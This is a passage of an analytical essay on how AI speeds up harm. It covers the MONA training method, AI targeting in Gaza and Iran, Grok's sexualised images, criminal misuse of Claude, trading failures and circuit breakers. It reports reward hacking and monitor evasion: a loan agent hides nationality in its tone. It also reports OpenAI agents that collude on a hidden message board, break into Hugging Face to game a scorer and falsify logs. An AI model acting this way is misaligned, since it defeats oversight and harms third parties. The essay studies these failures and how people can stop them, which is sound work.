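- **Judging loans:** A model rewrote a loan application without the applicant's nationality and then used only the rewritten text to decide. Nationality perfectly predicted the "right" answer in the invented data. With ordinary training, the model learned to signal it through tone, describing the same finances more favourably for a Welsh applicant than for an English one, while a monitor noticed almost nothing. With MONA, changing the nationality made no difference to the model's decisions.
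- **Moving boxes:** In a simple grid world, an agent was supposed to push one box into a hole, and a camera would then end the game. Agents trained to plan further ahead learned to block the camera with a box and push both boxes in. The fully short-sighted agent did not.

In each setting, the harmful strategy needed an early step that was rewarded only later, and MONA removed the reason to learn that step. The loan experiment is the most informative because the agent found a way around a monitor without anyone suggesting how. But the two language-model settings had only two steps each, and the models were versions of Gemini 1.5 Flash, which is now old. For the coding experiment, the researchers also had to prompt the model to be a bad programmer so that training could improve it.

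MONA requires the overseer to judge an action without waiting to see how it turns out. When Farquhar and colleagues based approval on what a fixed copy of the model later decided about the loan, the agent learned to signal nationality to that copy, and the cheating returned. An agent may still manipulate the overseer's immediate judgement, or cheat in a single step by writing a program that stores the expected answers. MONA also does not remove long-term goals that a model acquired elsewhere, such as in pre-training.

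MONA can also make an agent perform worse. In a 2016 match against the champion Lee Sedol, the Go program AlphaGo played a move that experts thought was a blunder but that turned out to be brilliant. An overseer would probably not have approved the move, so an agent trained with MONA would have been unlikely to learn it. Companies that compete on performance would therefore have a reason to avoid the method. Farquhar and colleagues advise against using it on today's systems and recommend better monitoring instead. They developed MONA for much more capable systems, whose plans people may no longer understand.

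### What each view concedes

Foresight can restrain an AI system through fear of punishment only if someone can detect the harm and respond. It will not restrain an agent that expects to escape detection, or to win so completely that nobody can retaliate, unless the agent also cares about its victims. The Swedish and New Zealand studies cannot settle how such an agent would behave, because hardly any of the people in them could have hoped to escape the law altogether.

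Even if foresight can make an agent dangerous, a short-sighted agent can be dangerous too. It may steal whenever theft brings an immediate reward, ignore a threat of shutdown next week, or cause an accident that a few seconds of planning would have prevented. MONA still uses foresight, but it relies on an overseer to look ahead for the agent, which works only as well as the overseer can predict.

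Patience does not have to lead to war, even in Fearon's example. If an outside authority could guarantee each state 50 in every period, that income would be worth 500 to B at a discount factor of 0.9, more than the 490 it expects from attacking. A would gain by the same amount. Fearon also notes that a rising state can sometimes prevent an attack by giving away part of its new strength, as European powers did when they gained territory and compensated their rivals. Similar guarantees could bind an AI system only if someone could still enforce them once the system was more capable than its overseers. The system would also have to trust people to keep their side.

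## Recorded cases of violence and exploitation

Armies, sexual abusers and hackers already use AI, so their record can be used to test the claim that AI makes human harm much faster and larger. A fair test must compare rates from before and after AI came into use, and it must count the people harmed, because software can make one step of a crime a thousand times faster without producing a thousand times as many victims. Few available figures meet both conditions.

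### Lavender in Gaza

In April 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham reported in +972 Magazine that Israel's army had used an AI system called Lavender to mark tens of thousands of people in Gaza as suspects for assassination. According to Fortune (2024), the software gave almost everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100, based on how many supposed characteristics of a militant they shared. The data behind the scores included some civil defence workers. The list had as many as 37,000 people on it at one point, and Abraham's sources said the army knew the system was only 90% accurate.

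Early in the war, the army gave officers sweeping approval to adopt the list without checking why the software had picked someone, according to Abraham, quoted in Longreads (2024). One source said the human staff were often a "rubber stamp". This source spent about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a bombing, just long enough to confirm that the target was male.

An officer who spent 20 seconds on each name could go through 37,000 names in about 206 hours, or 26 eight-hour working days. Spending an hour on each name would have taken 4,625 working days. Lavender made the long list possible, but the army saved the checking time by deciding not to check. If one name in ten was wrong, about 3,700 people on the list did not meet even the army's own criteria. Confirming that a target was male would have cleared only the women among them.

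Aviv Kochavi, who led the Israeli military until January 2023, said in an interview that year that intelligence staff used to produce about 50 targets a year in Gaza, whereas an AI system had produced 100 a day during the fighting of May 2021. That is 730 times the earlier rate, but he was comparing ordinary years with 11 days of war, when any army would look harder for targets. He was also counting targets identified, which may not all have been struck.

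The Conversation, citing +972's reporting, describes two related systems. Habsora identifies buildings to bomb, and a former intelligence officer called it "a mass assassination factory". "Where's Daddy?" alerts the army when someone on Lavender's list returns home, often to his family. Whoever set up these alerts could predict that relatives would be in the house, so a lack of foresight doesn't explain the danger to them.

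The Israeli military disputes how much its officers left to the software. According to a column in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2024), it says that the data are only advisory and that people still make the key decisions. Nover notes in *Israel's lethal AI* that the military's statement did not deny that Lavender exists. Abraham's sources are anonymous, and Fortune could not verify their claims. The two accounts overlap more than they seem to, since an officer who approves a name after 20 seconds has still made the decision, but they differ over how much judgement went into it.

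### The American campaign against Iran

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. They struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and 13,000 within a month, according to O'Connor's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026). American commanders relied on the Maven Smart System, an intelligence and command platform from the software company Palantir. According to Newsmax's *AI at War* (2026), the system grew out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon began in 2017 to help analysts who had more drone footage than they could review.

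Anthropic's model Claude was part of the platform. News' *US used AI-powered system to identify targets in Iran* (2026) relays a Washington Post report, based on unnamed sources, that Maven and Claude proposed hundreds of targets during the preparations, supplied their coordinates and ranked them by importance. One source said commanders could now make decisions in near-real time that had once taken weeks of preparation. Anthropic had refused to let the Pentagon use Claude for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. Hours before the bombing began, President Trump barred government agencies from using the company's technology but gave them six months to remove it, and the armed forces kept using Claude in the meantime.

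Republic World's *Maven Smart System Explained* reports that targeting information that once took 12 hours to deliver now arrives in less than a minute, and that in exercises 20 soldiers did work that had needed 2,000 people during the invasion of Iraq. The article does not explain where the 12-hour figure comes from, and the staffing figure comes from exercises, not the war with Iran.

Even if both figures are right, the bombing did not speed up by the factor of 720 that separates 12 hours from one minute. An average of about 430 targets a day adds up to 13,000 in a month. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a research institute in Washington, put the pace after three weeks at 300 to 500 a day, according to Newsmax. Aircraft still have to fly and crews still have to load missiles, so the bottleneck formula applies. By July, Admiral Brad Cooper, who commanded American forces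 in the region, had reportedly told the White House that the list of targets was "mostly exhausted", and faster software for finding targets adds little once few remain.

How much Maven added is unknown. The Pentagon and Palantir declined to comment on its performance, and American forces bombed on a large scale long before they had it. The first day's 1,000 targets are also a poor measure of the software's speed, because planners had already prepared for the attack.

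### The school in Minab

On the first day of the war, a strike hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh girls' school in the southern Iranian city of Minab. O'Connor reports a toll of 156 civilians, 120 of them children, while Money.bg's *Изкуственият интелект на Anthropic е насочил ударите по над 6000 цели* reports more than 165. According to Money.bg, a preliminary Pentagon inquiry found that an American cruise missile had probably hit the school, and people familiar with the findings blamed outdated coordinates from the Defense Intelligence Agency. Satellite photographs show that a barrier had separated the school from a neighbouring military site since about 2017. As of late November 2026, the Pentagon had not published its findings.

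O'Connor cites press reports that blame old intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI, so the AI's share of the blame is uncertain. A planner working with paper maps could have sent a missile to the same wrong coordinates. In 1988, the crew of the USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner without any AI, killing 290 people, and investigators blamed mistakes by overwhelmed personnel.

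Speed makes such mistakes harder to catch. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that operators have very little time to confirm that a target is military. In a hypothetical case where 1 proposed target in 200 is a school, clinic or home, a staff that prepares 20 targets a day would include one such building every ten days on average. At 400 targets a day, it would include two every day and have far less time to check each target.

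Larry Lewis, who has advised the American government on reducing civilian casualties, said that civilian deaths often come from unchallenged false assumptions. If AI copies what militaries already do, he told O'Connor, "it can speed up that type of error". He cares less about whether a person or a machine decides than about whether anyone checks the result afterwards. A former Pentagon official told the Associated Press, according to Money.bg, that the Trump administration had cut the staff responsible for preventing civilian deaths. If so, people weakened this safeguard themselves, for reasons unrelated to the software.

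In *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push*, Livingstone (2026) quotes a Ukrainian drone developer who says the Minab strike exposed a familiar danger of semi-autonomous warfare. The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran* accepts that AI sped up the "kill chain", the process from finding a target to destroying it, but argues that analysts must know when to question AI's recommendations.

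AI could in principle make bombing more careful, for instance by detecting murals on a school wall in a satellite photograph. Lewis says militaries rarely ask for tools that prevent civilian harm and so rarely get them. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an investigation for the monitoring group Airwars, examined early American use of AI targeting in Somalia and found no evidence that it reduced civilian harm. Civilian harm increased when the Americans introduced AI targeting. The timing alone doesn't show that AI caused the increase, since an air campaign can intensify or move to more crowded places for other reasons. But the finding is a reason not to assume that faster targeting is also more precise.

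### Sexualised images from Grok

On 29 December 2025, users of the social network X gained a feature that let them alter photographs with Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI. They could change a picture of a real person by typing a prompt such as "put her in a bikini", according to a news report on LexisNexis. Many used it on pictures of women, and some used it on pictures of children.

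The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a British non-profit, estimated how many sexualised images Grok had made in the first 11 days. It took a random sample of 20,000 from the roughly 4.6 million images that Grok produced in that time and classified them with the help of AI. As The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* sets out, 12,995 of them were sexualised. The estimate follows by multiplication:

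(12,995 ÷ 20,000) × 4.6 million ≈ 3 million sexualised images

Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* puts the rate at about 190 a minute. The sample also included 101 sexualised images of children, which gives an estimated total of about 23,000, or one every 41 seconds.

Sampling error would shift the larger estimate by only about 1% either way. The estimate for children comes from far fewer images, and chance alone could put the true number anywhere from about 19,000 to 28,000. Classification errors are a bigger risk, because an AI tool that misclassifies a certain kind of picture will do so throughout the sample. Particle.news' *Estimate Puts Grok’s Sexualized Outputs at 3 Million in 11 Days* also points out that CCDH did not assess whether the people pictured had consented to the edits. Three million is therefore an estimate of sexualised images, not of victims.

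The New York Times (2026) separately analysed 525,000 images that Grok had posted between 1 and 7 January. Its staff used one AI model to find images of women and another to judge whether they were sexual, then checked a selection by hand. The analysis is now in the records of the US House of Representatives. The Decoder reports the result as at least 1.8 million sexualised images of women in nine days, or 200,000 a day. CCDH's figure, which also covers men and children, is about 273,000 a day. The two groups used different methods and reached similar numbers, so the order of magnitude is fairly secure.

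Neither analysis includes a rate from before the feature existed. People had made fake nude pictures for years, first by hand and later with specialised apps. If a skilled forger needed ten minutes per picture and so made 48 in an eight-hour day, matching Grok's output would take about 5,700 forgers working every day. This comparison exaggerates the change for anyone who already used a specialised app, but most people on X had neither the skill nor the app, and the new feature let them make these pictures without either.

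X began to limit the feature after 11 days. According to The Independent, X restricted it to paying users on 9 January and added technical barriers against undressing people on 14 January. X also blocked the feature in places where such images are illegal. The separate Grok app reportedly still generated undressed images of real people after that. Several countries banned Grok. If X had acted after one day, Grok would have made about 273,000 sexualised images at the same average rate, instead of 3 million.

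xAI chose to give millions of people an easy way to undress others in images. Users picked the targets, and Grok did work that would otherwise have required skill and labour. The later restrictions limited who could use the software and which requests it would carry out, but did not slow it down. Its speed did not prevent xAI from imposing the same limits in December.

### Abuse images that analysts find

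The Internet Watch Foundation, a British organisation that finds and works to remove online child sexual abuse material, has counted AI-generated material since 2023. Its analysts assessed 8,029 realistic AI-generated images and videos in 2025, according to its *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse* (2026). These included 3,443 videos, up from 13 in 2024. The analysts placed 65% of the videos in the most severe category under British law.

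The number of AI-generated child sexual abuse videos grew 265-fold from 2024 to 2025, but it started close to zero because realistic AI video had only just become possible. The total number of images and videos rose by only 14%, according to the Internet Watch Foundation's *‘Dangerous’ AI child sexual abuse reaches record high* (2026), so the number of still images must have fallen, from roughly 7,000 to about 4,600. Offenders may have moved from pictures to videos, or analysts may have come across different collections.

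Still images increased again in 2026. The IWF assessed 6,310 in the first half of the year, 40% more than in all of 2025, according to *AI-generated child sexual abuse images in first half of 2026 already exceed* (2026), a bdnews24 article. Because that total covers only six months, the monthly rate was about 2.8 times that of 2025.

| What the IWF counted | Earlier figure | Later figure | Change in rate |
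|---|---|---|---|
| AI videos | 13 in 2024 | 3,443 in 2025 | 265 times |
| AI images and videos together | about 7,000 in 2024 | 8,029 in 2025 | 1.14 times |
| Reports containing realistic AI material | 193 in 2024 | 491 in 2025 | 2.5 times |
| Still AI images | about 4,500 in 2025 | 6,310 in half of 2026 | 2.8 times |

The figures for reports come from the Internet Watch Foundation's *Reports of AI-generated child sexual abuse imagery soar by 154%* (2026). A single report can contain many images, so the numbers of reports and images can grow at different rates.

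All these figures cover only what analysts found and assessed, which depends on how many analysts there are and where they look. They also compare AI material with earlier AI material. Showing that AI has greatly increased the total amount of child sexual abuse material would require comparing totals from before and after AI. The IWF reports that AI material is still a relatively small share of what it handles, so AI has not multiplied the total it finds by ten or a hundred.

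AI-generated images can do serious harm even when they are a small share of abuse imagery. Offenders can train image generators on photographs of real abuse, which the IWF says victimises the survivors again. In the first half of 2026, children made 420 reports of fake sexual images of themselves to Report Remove, a service that blocks intimate images from spreading online, compared with 397 in all of 2025. Some of these fakes may come from ordinary image editing, according to the CADE Project's *Reports of fake sexual images involving children rise in the UK* (2026).

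The IWF wants laws that require companies to build models incapable of producing child sexual abuse material. According to The Free Press Journal's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%* (2026), Britain has already made it illegal to adapt a model to produce this material or to distribute such a model. The intent comes from the people who make and trade the images, as it did when they used cameras.

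### Extortion with Claude

Anthropic (2025) described a criminal who used Claude Code, the company's programming tool, to steal data and threaten to release it. According to a summary on Particle.news, the criminal targeted at least 17 organisations, including hospitals, emergency services and religious institutions, and demanded between about $75,000 and more than $500,000. A second Particle.news summary, *Anthropic Reports Real-World Criminal Use of Claude, Tightens Safeguards*, gives the period of the attacks as one month.

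Security Boulevard's *Anthropic Report Shows Bad Actors Abusing Claude in Attacks* (2025) describes a case of extortion in which Claude decided which data to take and how to word "psychologically targeted" demands. Claude also studied the victims' finances to work out how much to ask for. A person made the threat, but the case is good evidence that a model can skilfully use human methods of extortion when someone asks it to.

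The small number of criminals is more remarkable than the number of victims, because a gang with enough skilled members could attack 17 organisations in a month without AI. With AI, one person could do work that had required an expert team, so more people can attempt it.

### Espionage with Claude

In September 2025 Anthropic detected an espionage campaign that it attributes to a Chinese state-sponsored group. *Disrupting the first reported AI orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (Anthropic, 2025) reports about 30 targets and estimates that AI did 80% to 90% of the work. People chose the targets and approved the main steps, and only a small number of the intrusions succeeded.

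Claude also overstated its findings and sometimes invented results. For example, it claimed to have login details that did not work, and it presented publicly available information as an important discovery. The hackers had to check its work, which slowed them down.

By the bottleneck formula, Anthropic's estimate of 80% to 90% automation limits the speed-up to between 5 and 10 times. This assumes the estimate is a share of working time, which may be wrong, since the tasks left to people could be much quicker or slower than the rest.

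A year later the gains seemed larger. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers activity the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. It includes several cases in which one operator or a small group pursued dozens of victims at once, work that would have taken a whole team a year earlier, according to unwire.hk's *Anthropic 揭 7 大 Claude 濫用類別 由網絡攻擊到導彈研發* (2026). Individual intrusions took only two or three hours. People often oversaw the operations instead of carrying them out themselves, according to Reuters' *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026).

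In one attack on a software provider, hackers took data belonging to about 200 of its customers in roughly 34 hours. AI agents did nearly all of the work, according to Hindustan Times' *Phishing, weapons and spying* (2026). The extortionist of 2025 targeted 17 organisations in a month. The 250-fold difference in rate is misleading because the extortionist targeted separate organisations, while the later hackers broke into one provider that held data for all 200. Human hackers have also exploited such connections, as in the SolarWinds breach, which came to light in 2020 and reached thousands of organisations through a single supplier.

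### Surveillance and weapons

Some of the clearest gains from AI in the 2026 report are in government surveillance. A consultant in Bamako, Mali, used Claude in place of an engineering team to build a system that monitors about 25 million SIM cards, according to unwire.hk. Anthropic believes the consultant has links to Mali's state security service. The system bypasses a legal rule that required a court warrant before phone companies disclosed certain records. Anthropic could close the consultant's account but could not switch off the finished system, which runs on other models inside Mali.

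In China, a unit that gathers intelligence on religious affairs replaced several teams of analysts with a single office that uses AI to produce thousands of investigative reports a month. The smaller staff also leaves fewer people who might object or leak information.

A unit in northern Yemen used Claude to write software for several rockets and missiles. Anthropic's safeguards blocked some of its requests but not all. Claude sped up the coding, but the unit still had to build a rocket and test it. It test-fired a guided rocket, apparently without success, and Anthropic has seen no evidence that it built a working weapon.

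Anthropic is the only source for all these cases. Outsiders cannot examine the accounts, and the company sees what people do with Claude but much less of what they do elsewhere. Striking cases help Anthropic persuade customers that it catches criminals, and they support its long-standing argument that advanced AI is dangerous enough to need regulation. But these reports also describe harm done with its own product, which a company would usually prefer to hide.

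The selection of cases is a more definite problem than bias. Anthropic acknowledges that its cases "aren't typical misuse" and that it chose the most notable and novel ones. It separately studied 832 accounts that it banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026, most of which never appeared in its published case studies. The cases therefore show what determined people can do with Claude but not how much the average criminal gains from it.

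### How large the changes were

The Grok episode is the strongest evidence of a change of several orders of magnitude, although no baseline was measured. The harm consisted of making and posting the images, and software did both, which left users no slow step except choosing a victim. The IWF's 265-fold increase in videos is weaker evidence because it started from only 13 videos, and the other IWF figures less than tripled.

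In war, the increases of several hundred times were in drawing up and preparing targets. The number of strikes rose by less, because people still have to fly the aircraft and there are only so many targets to bomb. It is unknown how much AI increased civilian deaths. The increase in hacking falls between those in target preparation and strikes. Hacking is done almost entirely on computers, but people still chose targets, checked results and handled stolen data. Anthropic's cases are best read as showing that one person can now do the work of a team, which might mean a gain of 5 or 20 times, depending on the team's size. A claim that the number of victims rose 1,000 times would need much better evidence than Anthropic has published.

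People intended the harm in all three kinds of case. Commanders wanted to destroy an enemy, users wanted to humiliate women, and hackers wanted money or secrets. They differed in what they let the software decide. Grok's users picked each victim themselves, while Israeli officers let software propose whom to kill and the extortionist let Claude decide what to steal. None of these cases shows what AI agents do when nobody has asked for harm, as happened in the attack on Hugging Face.

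## Whether people can stop fast harm in time

A commander or a blackmailer can keep a harmful process going for as long as it serves him. Harm that nobody wants usually continues only until someone notices and stops it, so the danger of speed depends on how long people take to intervene. Wiener feared that people would react too slowly to keep control. Two failures in automated trading and one attack by AI agents give some idea of how long intervention takes.

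### Knight Capital

Knight Capital was an American broker that handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. On 1 August 2012, its order-routing software received 212 small customer orders and responded by sending millions of orders to the market over about 45 minutes. These resulted in over 4 million trades in 154 stocks, or about 1,500 a second. The Securities and Exchange Commission, the US securities regulator, described the failure in a settlement order, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013). Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it didn't want and had sold about $3.15 billion of shares it didn't own. It lost more than $460 million on these positions, or about $10 million for each minute the fault lasted.

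This happened because a technician had installed new software on only seven of Knight's eight servers. The eighth still held a program that Knight had stopped using in 2003. The program originally counted the shares it traded and stopped when an order was complete, but Knight moved the counter in 2005 and did not test the program again. When the new orders activated it, it kept trading after they were complete.

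Knight's systems sent 97 automatic e-mails that named the error, starting at 8:01 that morning. The market opened at 9:30, so the staff had almost an hour and a half to act, about twice as long as the failure itself lasted. But Knight had not designed these e-mails as alerts, and employees generally did not read them. When trading began, senior staff saw a huge position building up in one account. Their monitoring screen did not display the account's limit, lagged when trading was heavy, and could not block orders. They also had no instructions on when to disconnect a faulty system. While orders were still going out, Knight removed the new software from the seven servers that were working correctly, which activated the old program on those as well.

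An automatic limit could have acted much sooner. Knight had set a $2 million limit on the account's total position but had not connected it to anything that could stop trading. The unwanted positions reached about $6.65 billion. If they built up evenly, they passed $2 million within the first second. Knight already used automatic shutdowns for some strategies in one of its trading groups. In October 2011, it had lost nearly $7.5 million when a trading desk used test data by mistake, but it responded by fixing that particular problem.

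### The flash crash of 2010

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, a fund manager's program began selling E-Mini contracts, futures whose price follows the S&P 500 index of large American companies. According to WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash*, the program sold 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time. High-frequency traders bought the contracts for about nine minutes, then sold heavily for three. Their trading increased the volume, so the program sold faster.

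This feedback can grow without limit. If fast traders pass each contract among themselves *n* times, every contract the program sells adds *n* trades to the volume, so the program sells another 0.09 × *n* contracts a minute later. When *n* is above about 11, each round of selling is bigger than the last. The program was selling at a pace meant for a busy market, even though there were few real buyers.

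The fund manager's program had sold about 35,000 E-Mini contracts by 2:45 pm, 13 minutes after it started. At 2:45:28 an automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange (CME) paused E-Mini trading for five seconds. Selling pressure then eased, buyers returned and prices began to recover, according to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*. The program kept selling until 2:51, while prices rose. The pause helped even though nobody had yet found the cause or switched the program off.

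Trading in individual shares was still disrupted. *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), a joint report by staff of the futures and securities regulators, the CFTC and SEC, reports over 20,000 trades in more than 300 securities at prices more than 60% away from their values moments earlier. The main indices nevertheless closed only about 3% down, and the exchanges cancelled those trades.

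CME Group, which runs the exchange, told regulators that the E-Mini stopped falling at the pause while the stock market, which had no such safeguard, kept falling steeply. The comparison is useful, but it comes from the company that designed the pause. FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash* reports that an official advisory committee also thought the pause had worked well, but warned that five seconds might be too short after major news.

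The New York Stock Exchange had its own rule for slowing trading in a falling stock, but rival exchanges, which handled much of the trading, didn't follow it. Euromoney's *FX comment* reports that the regulators suspected this mismatch deepened the crash.

### How circuit breakers work

A circuit breaker stops trading when a price crosses a threshold set in advance, so nobody has to diagnose the problem first. Before 3:25 pm, American exchanges halt all share trading for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls 7% below the previous day's close, and again if the fall reaches 13%. A fall of 20% at any time closes the market for the day.

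The 7% rule halted trading four times in March 2020, as COVID-19 spread. On 16 March the index crossed the threshold one second after trading opened, before most of its shares had completed their opening auctions, and no official could have decided to halt trading that quickly.

The *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021) concludes that the circuit breaker "worked as intended" and appears to have calmed the market without causing harm. Representatives of the exchanges wrote it with advisers from six trading and investment firms, so the industry was judging its own rules. We also don't know what would have happened without the halts. On three of the four days with halts, the index closed below the 7% threshold, with losses of 7.6%, 9.5% and 12%. On the fourth, 18 March, it recovered to finish 5.2% down. Investors still had good reasons to sell after a 15-minute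 halt, because a pandemic was spreading.

The group opposed lowering the threshold to 5% because, in the industry's earlier experience, low thresholds halted trading too readily. But a market-wide threshold can miss a disaster inside one firm. Knight needed a limit on its own orders because its losses could threaten the company without the S&P 500 falling nearly 7%.

### The attack on Hugging Face

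The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 was much slower than either trading failure, but OpenAI took much longer to stop its agents. OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit software flaws and had switched off some of its usual safeguards. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to work separately had begun using a shared message board. The agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 agents joined the attack. Two of the investigators work for METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, and the third works for Redwood Research, which studies AI safety.

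Many of the agents had impossible tasks and looked for a way to get a passing score anyway. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked, rather than to steal answers. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) gives more weight to the search for solutions online. Both accounts describe cheating on a test, and neither suggests that the agents wanted to hurt Hugging Face. The agents believed the scorer would check how they had obtained an answer, but OpenAI's version did not, so the attack did not improve their scores.

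The investigators spent six days at OpenAI, which could remove non-public information from their report. They relied on AI agents to read much of the material, though they describe the agents as often unreliable. Their investigation did not cover how OpenAI detected and handled the incident, so the dates below come mostly from the companies.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees an agent using an improvised message board, and cases of forbidden internet access |
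| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert, and staff decide that the test need not stop |
| 5 July | Staff investigate an outage, find that agents have compromised an internal service and take it offline |
| 7 July | Tests of hacking ability resume |
| 8 July | Agents set up a new message board |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face's systems |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack without knowing who is responsible |
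| 19 July | A new alert leads OpenAI to investigate |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents to the attack and begins containment |
| 21 July | OpenAI announces that its models were responsible |

The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that five days passed between the two public announcements. On 17 July, OpenAI had contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data.

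The agents acted slowly enough for people to react. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* reports 7,677 recorded actions on 11 July, the busiest day, or one every 11 seconds on average. Knight's software made more than 7,677 trades in six seconds. OpenAI had time to intervene, but the people in charge did not understand what was happening. Wiener's factory owner similarly learns too late that he should have stopped production.

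The damage was small compared with the access the agents gained. According to Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*, they obtained administrator-level control over part of Hugging Face's infrastructure, but the only customer content they reached was five datasets that seem to relate to tests of hacking ability. Agents looking for money or secrets could have done more damage with two days of such access.

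### Who noticed, and how late

| | Knight Capital | Flash crash | Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earliest known warning | E-mails 89 minutes before the market opened | Falling prices | Agents' messages, over six weeks before the attack |
| Who or what detected the harm | Senior staff | The exchange's software | Hugging Face's AI-assisted monitoring |
| Time from start to first effective stop | About 45 minutes | About 13 minutes | About two days |
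| What stopped it | Knight stopped sending orders | An automatic pause | Hugging Face cut off access, though many agents had already finished |

Among the three cases, only the exchange's software acted before anyone understood the problem. Knight's staff kept the faulty system connected while they searched for a cause. At OpenAI, the team that saw the message board in May and the leaders who handled the July outage had different information. Taking the compromised service offline happened to erase the messages, but the leaders did not yet understand how agents were using the service to communicate. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these as warnings that the company missed or failed to act on.

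Staff correctly traced the alert of 27 June to the test and still let the test run. OpenAI does not explain the decision in its technical report. A likely difficulty is that an agent taking a hacking test is supposed to behave like a hacker, so its alarming behaviour is easy to mistake for ordinary work.

Hugging Face cut off access on 13 July, according to Philipp Dubach's summary of its technical report. It is unclear how much this did to end the attack, because many of the agents' runs had already ended on 12 July, for reasons Wijk and colleagues do not know. Other agents turned back to OpenAI's internal network and kept working there until 19 July. Their activity set off the alert that finally led OpenAI to discover what had happened. OpenAI might have taken even longer without that alert.

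### Whether faster defenders keep up

Kapoor and Narayanan point out that defenders can use AI too, and Hugging Face did. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says the company first detected the attack using a language model that helped separate real threats from the daily noise of security alerts. The company then used AI agents to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events, and reports that they did "in hours what would usually take days".

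This is encouraging, but it is one company's estimate about one attack. The faster analysis was of a break-in that had already happened, so it was useful for repairs and for finding the culprit but could not prevent the break-in. People must also notice a problem, decide how to respond and then act, and under the bottleneck formula, faster analysis does not shorten those steps.

The remaining delays are often organisational. The agents moved through Hugging Face's systems over a weekend. The company has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a responder within minutes on any day, which suggests that its weekend cover had been too slow. When Hugging Face used AI to analyse the attack, safeguards on the commercial models it tried first blocked the attack records because they could not distinguish a defender from an attacker. The company had to switch to GLM-5.2, a freely downloadable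 model that it could run on its own computers.

OpenAI acted quickly once it understood the problem. In the first hours of 20 July, its responders disabled 311 storage areas that agents had used for messages and removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created. Shutting down the models completely took longer. The company stopped all training and use of the main model responsible on 25 July, and on 29 July it shut down another version from the same family that it had only just identified. A company may therefore need days to find every copy of a model, even when it owns them all.

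The attack could probably have been detected earlier. OpenAI had not used the automatic reviewer from its commercial products in the test. It later ran that reviewer on some records of the attack and found that it would have flagged many of the dangerous actions. The SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* argues that the attacker used known methods, though with new speed and autonomy, so familiar precautions such as limiting what each account can do still apply.

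However, a reviewer that flags dangerous actions afterwards may be hard to use as an automatic stop. Suppose it checks 100,000 agent runs a day, of which 10 are dangerous. If it catches 9 of those 10 and wrongly flags 1% of the rest, it raises about 1,000 false alarms and 9 correct ones. Checking them all at ten minutes each would take 21 people a full working day. Stopping every flagged run automatically would avoid that work but interrupt about 1,000 harmless runs. A company might accept that many interruptions in a laboratory but not in a hospital.

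### When automatic stops work

Conditions favored the pause in 2010. A price is easy to measure, the CME controlled all trading in the contract, and exchanges could cancel the worst share trades afterwards. Buyers were also ready to return once the selling eased. An automatic stop is most likely to work under such conditions, which may not hold for AI agents.

AI agents' behaviour is harder to measure than a price, and the agents may interfere with the measurement. The agents in OpenAI's test expected the scorer to read the records of their actions, so they looked for ways to falsify those records. Wijk and colleagues found successful falsification in about 7% of the records they examined, though always on a small scale. A monitor that relies on such records could miss the actions that are most important to catch. A monitor that agents cannot alter, such as an externally enforced limit on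 network traffic, would be safer but would reveal less about what the agents were doing.

Agents can also spread beyond the systems that any one operator can shut down. The ones that attacked Hugging Face used several outside services, each controlled by a different company. Stopping a group like this may require several companies to act at once, and each may not know that the others are involved. The New York rule for slowing trading had a similar weakness because it applied to only one of the market's many exchanges.

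A pause does little good if the same process resumes. OpenAI took the compromised service offline on 5 July, repaired it and restarted its tests two days later. The agents still had impossible tasks and a reason to cooperate, and by the next day they had a new message board. A market halt may give new buyers time to arrive, but a pause gives an agent with an unchanged task no reason to behave differently.

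Some damage cannot be undone. A company can replace a stolen password, but it can't make a stolen medical record private again, and pausing a system can't bring back someone killed by a missile. Preventing such harm means stopping the system before it acts, for instance by making it wait for permission. If a person spent a minute approving each action, an agent that takes 1,000 actions an hour would slow to 60. If only 1 action in 200 were irreversible, approving just those would take five minutes an hour, but someone would have to identify them in advance.

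## How well AI systems foresee consequences

If an AI agent could recognise which of its actions would be irreversible, it could ask for permission before taking them, and people wouldn't have to list those actions in advance. To do this, the agent would need to predict the damage, give it enough weight and then hold back. Researchers have mostly tested these abilities separately, and they have far more evidence about prediction than about the other two.

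### Forecasting events in the news

A forecaster gives a probability, and the Brier score measures how far it was from what happened:

Brier score = (*p* − *o*)²

Here *p* is the probability the forecaster gave to an event, and *o* is 1 if it happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. Someone who gives an event an 80% chance scores 0.04 if it happens and 0.64 if it doesn't. Someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25.

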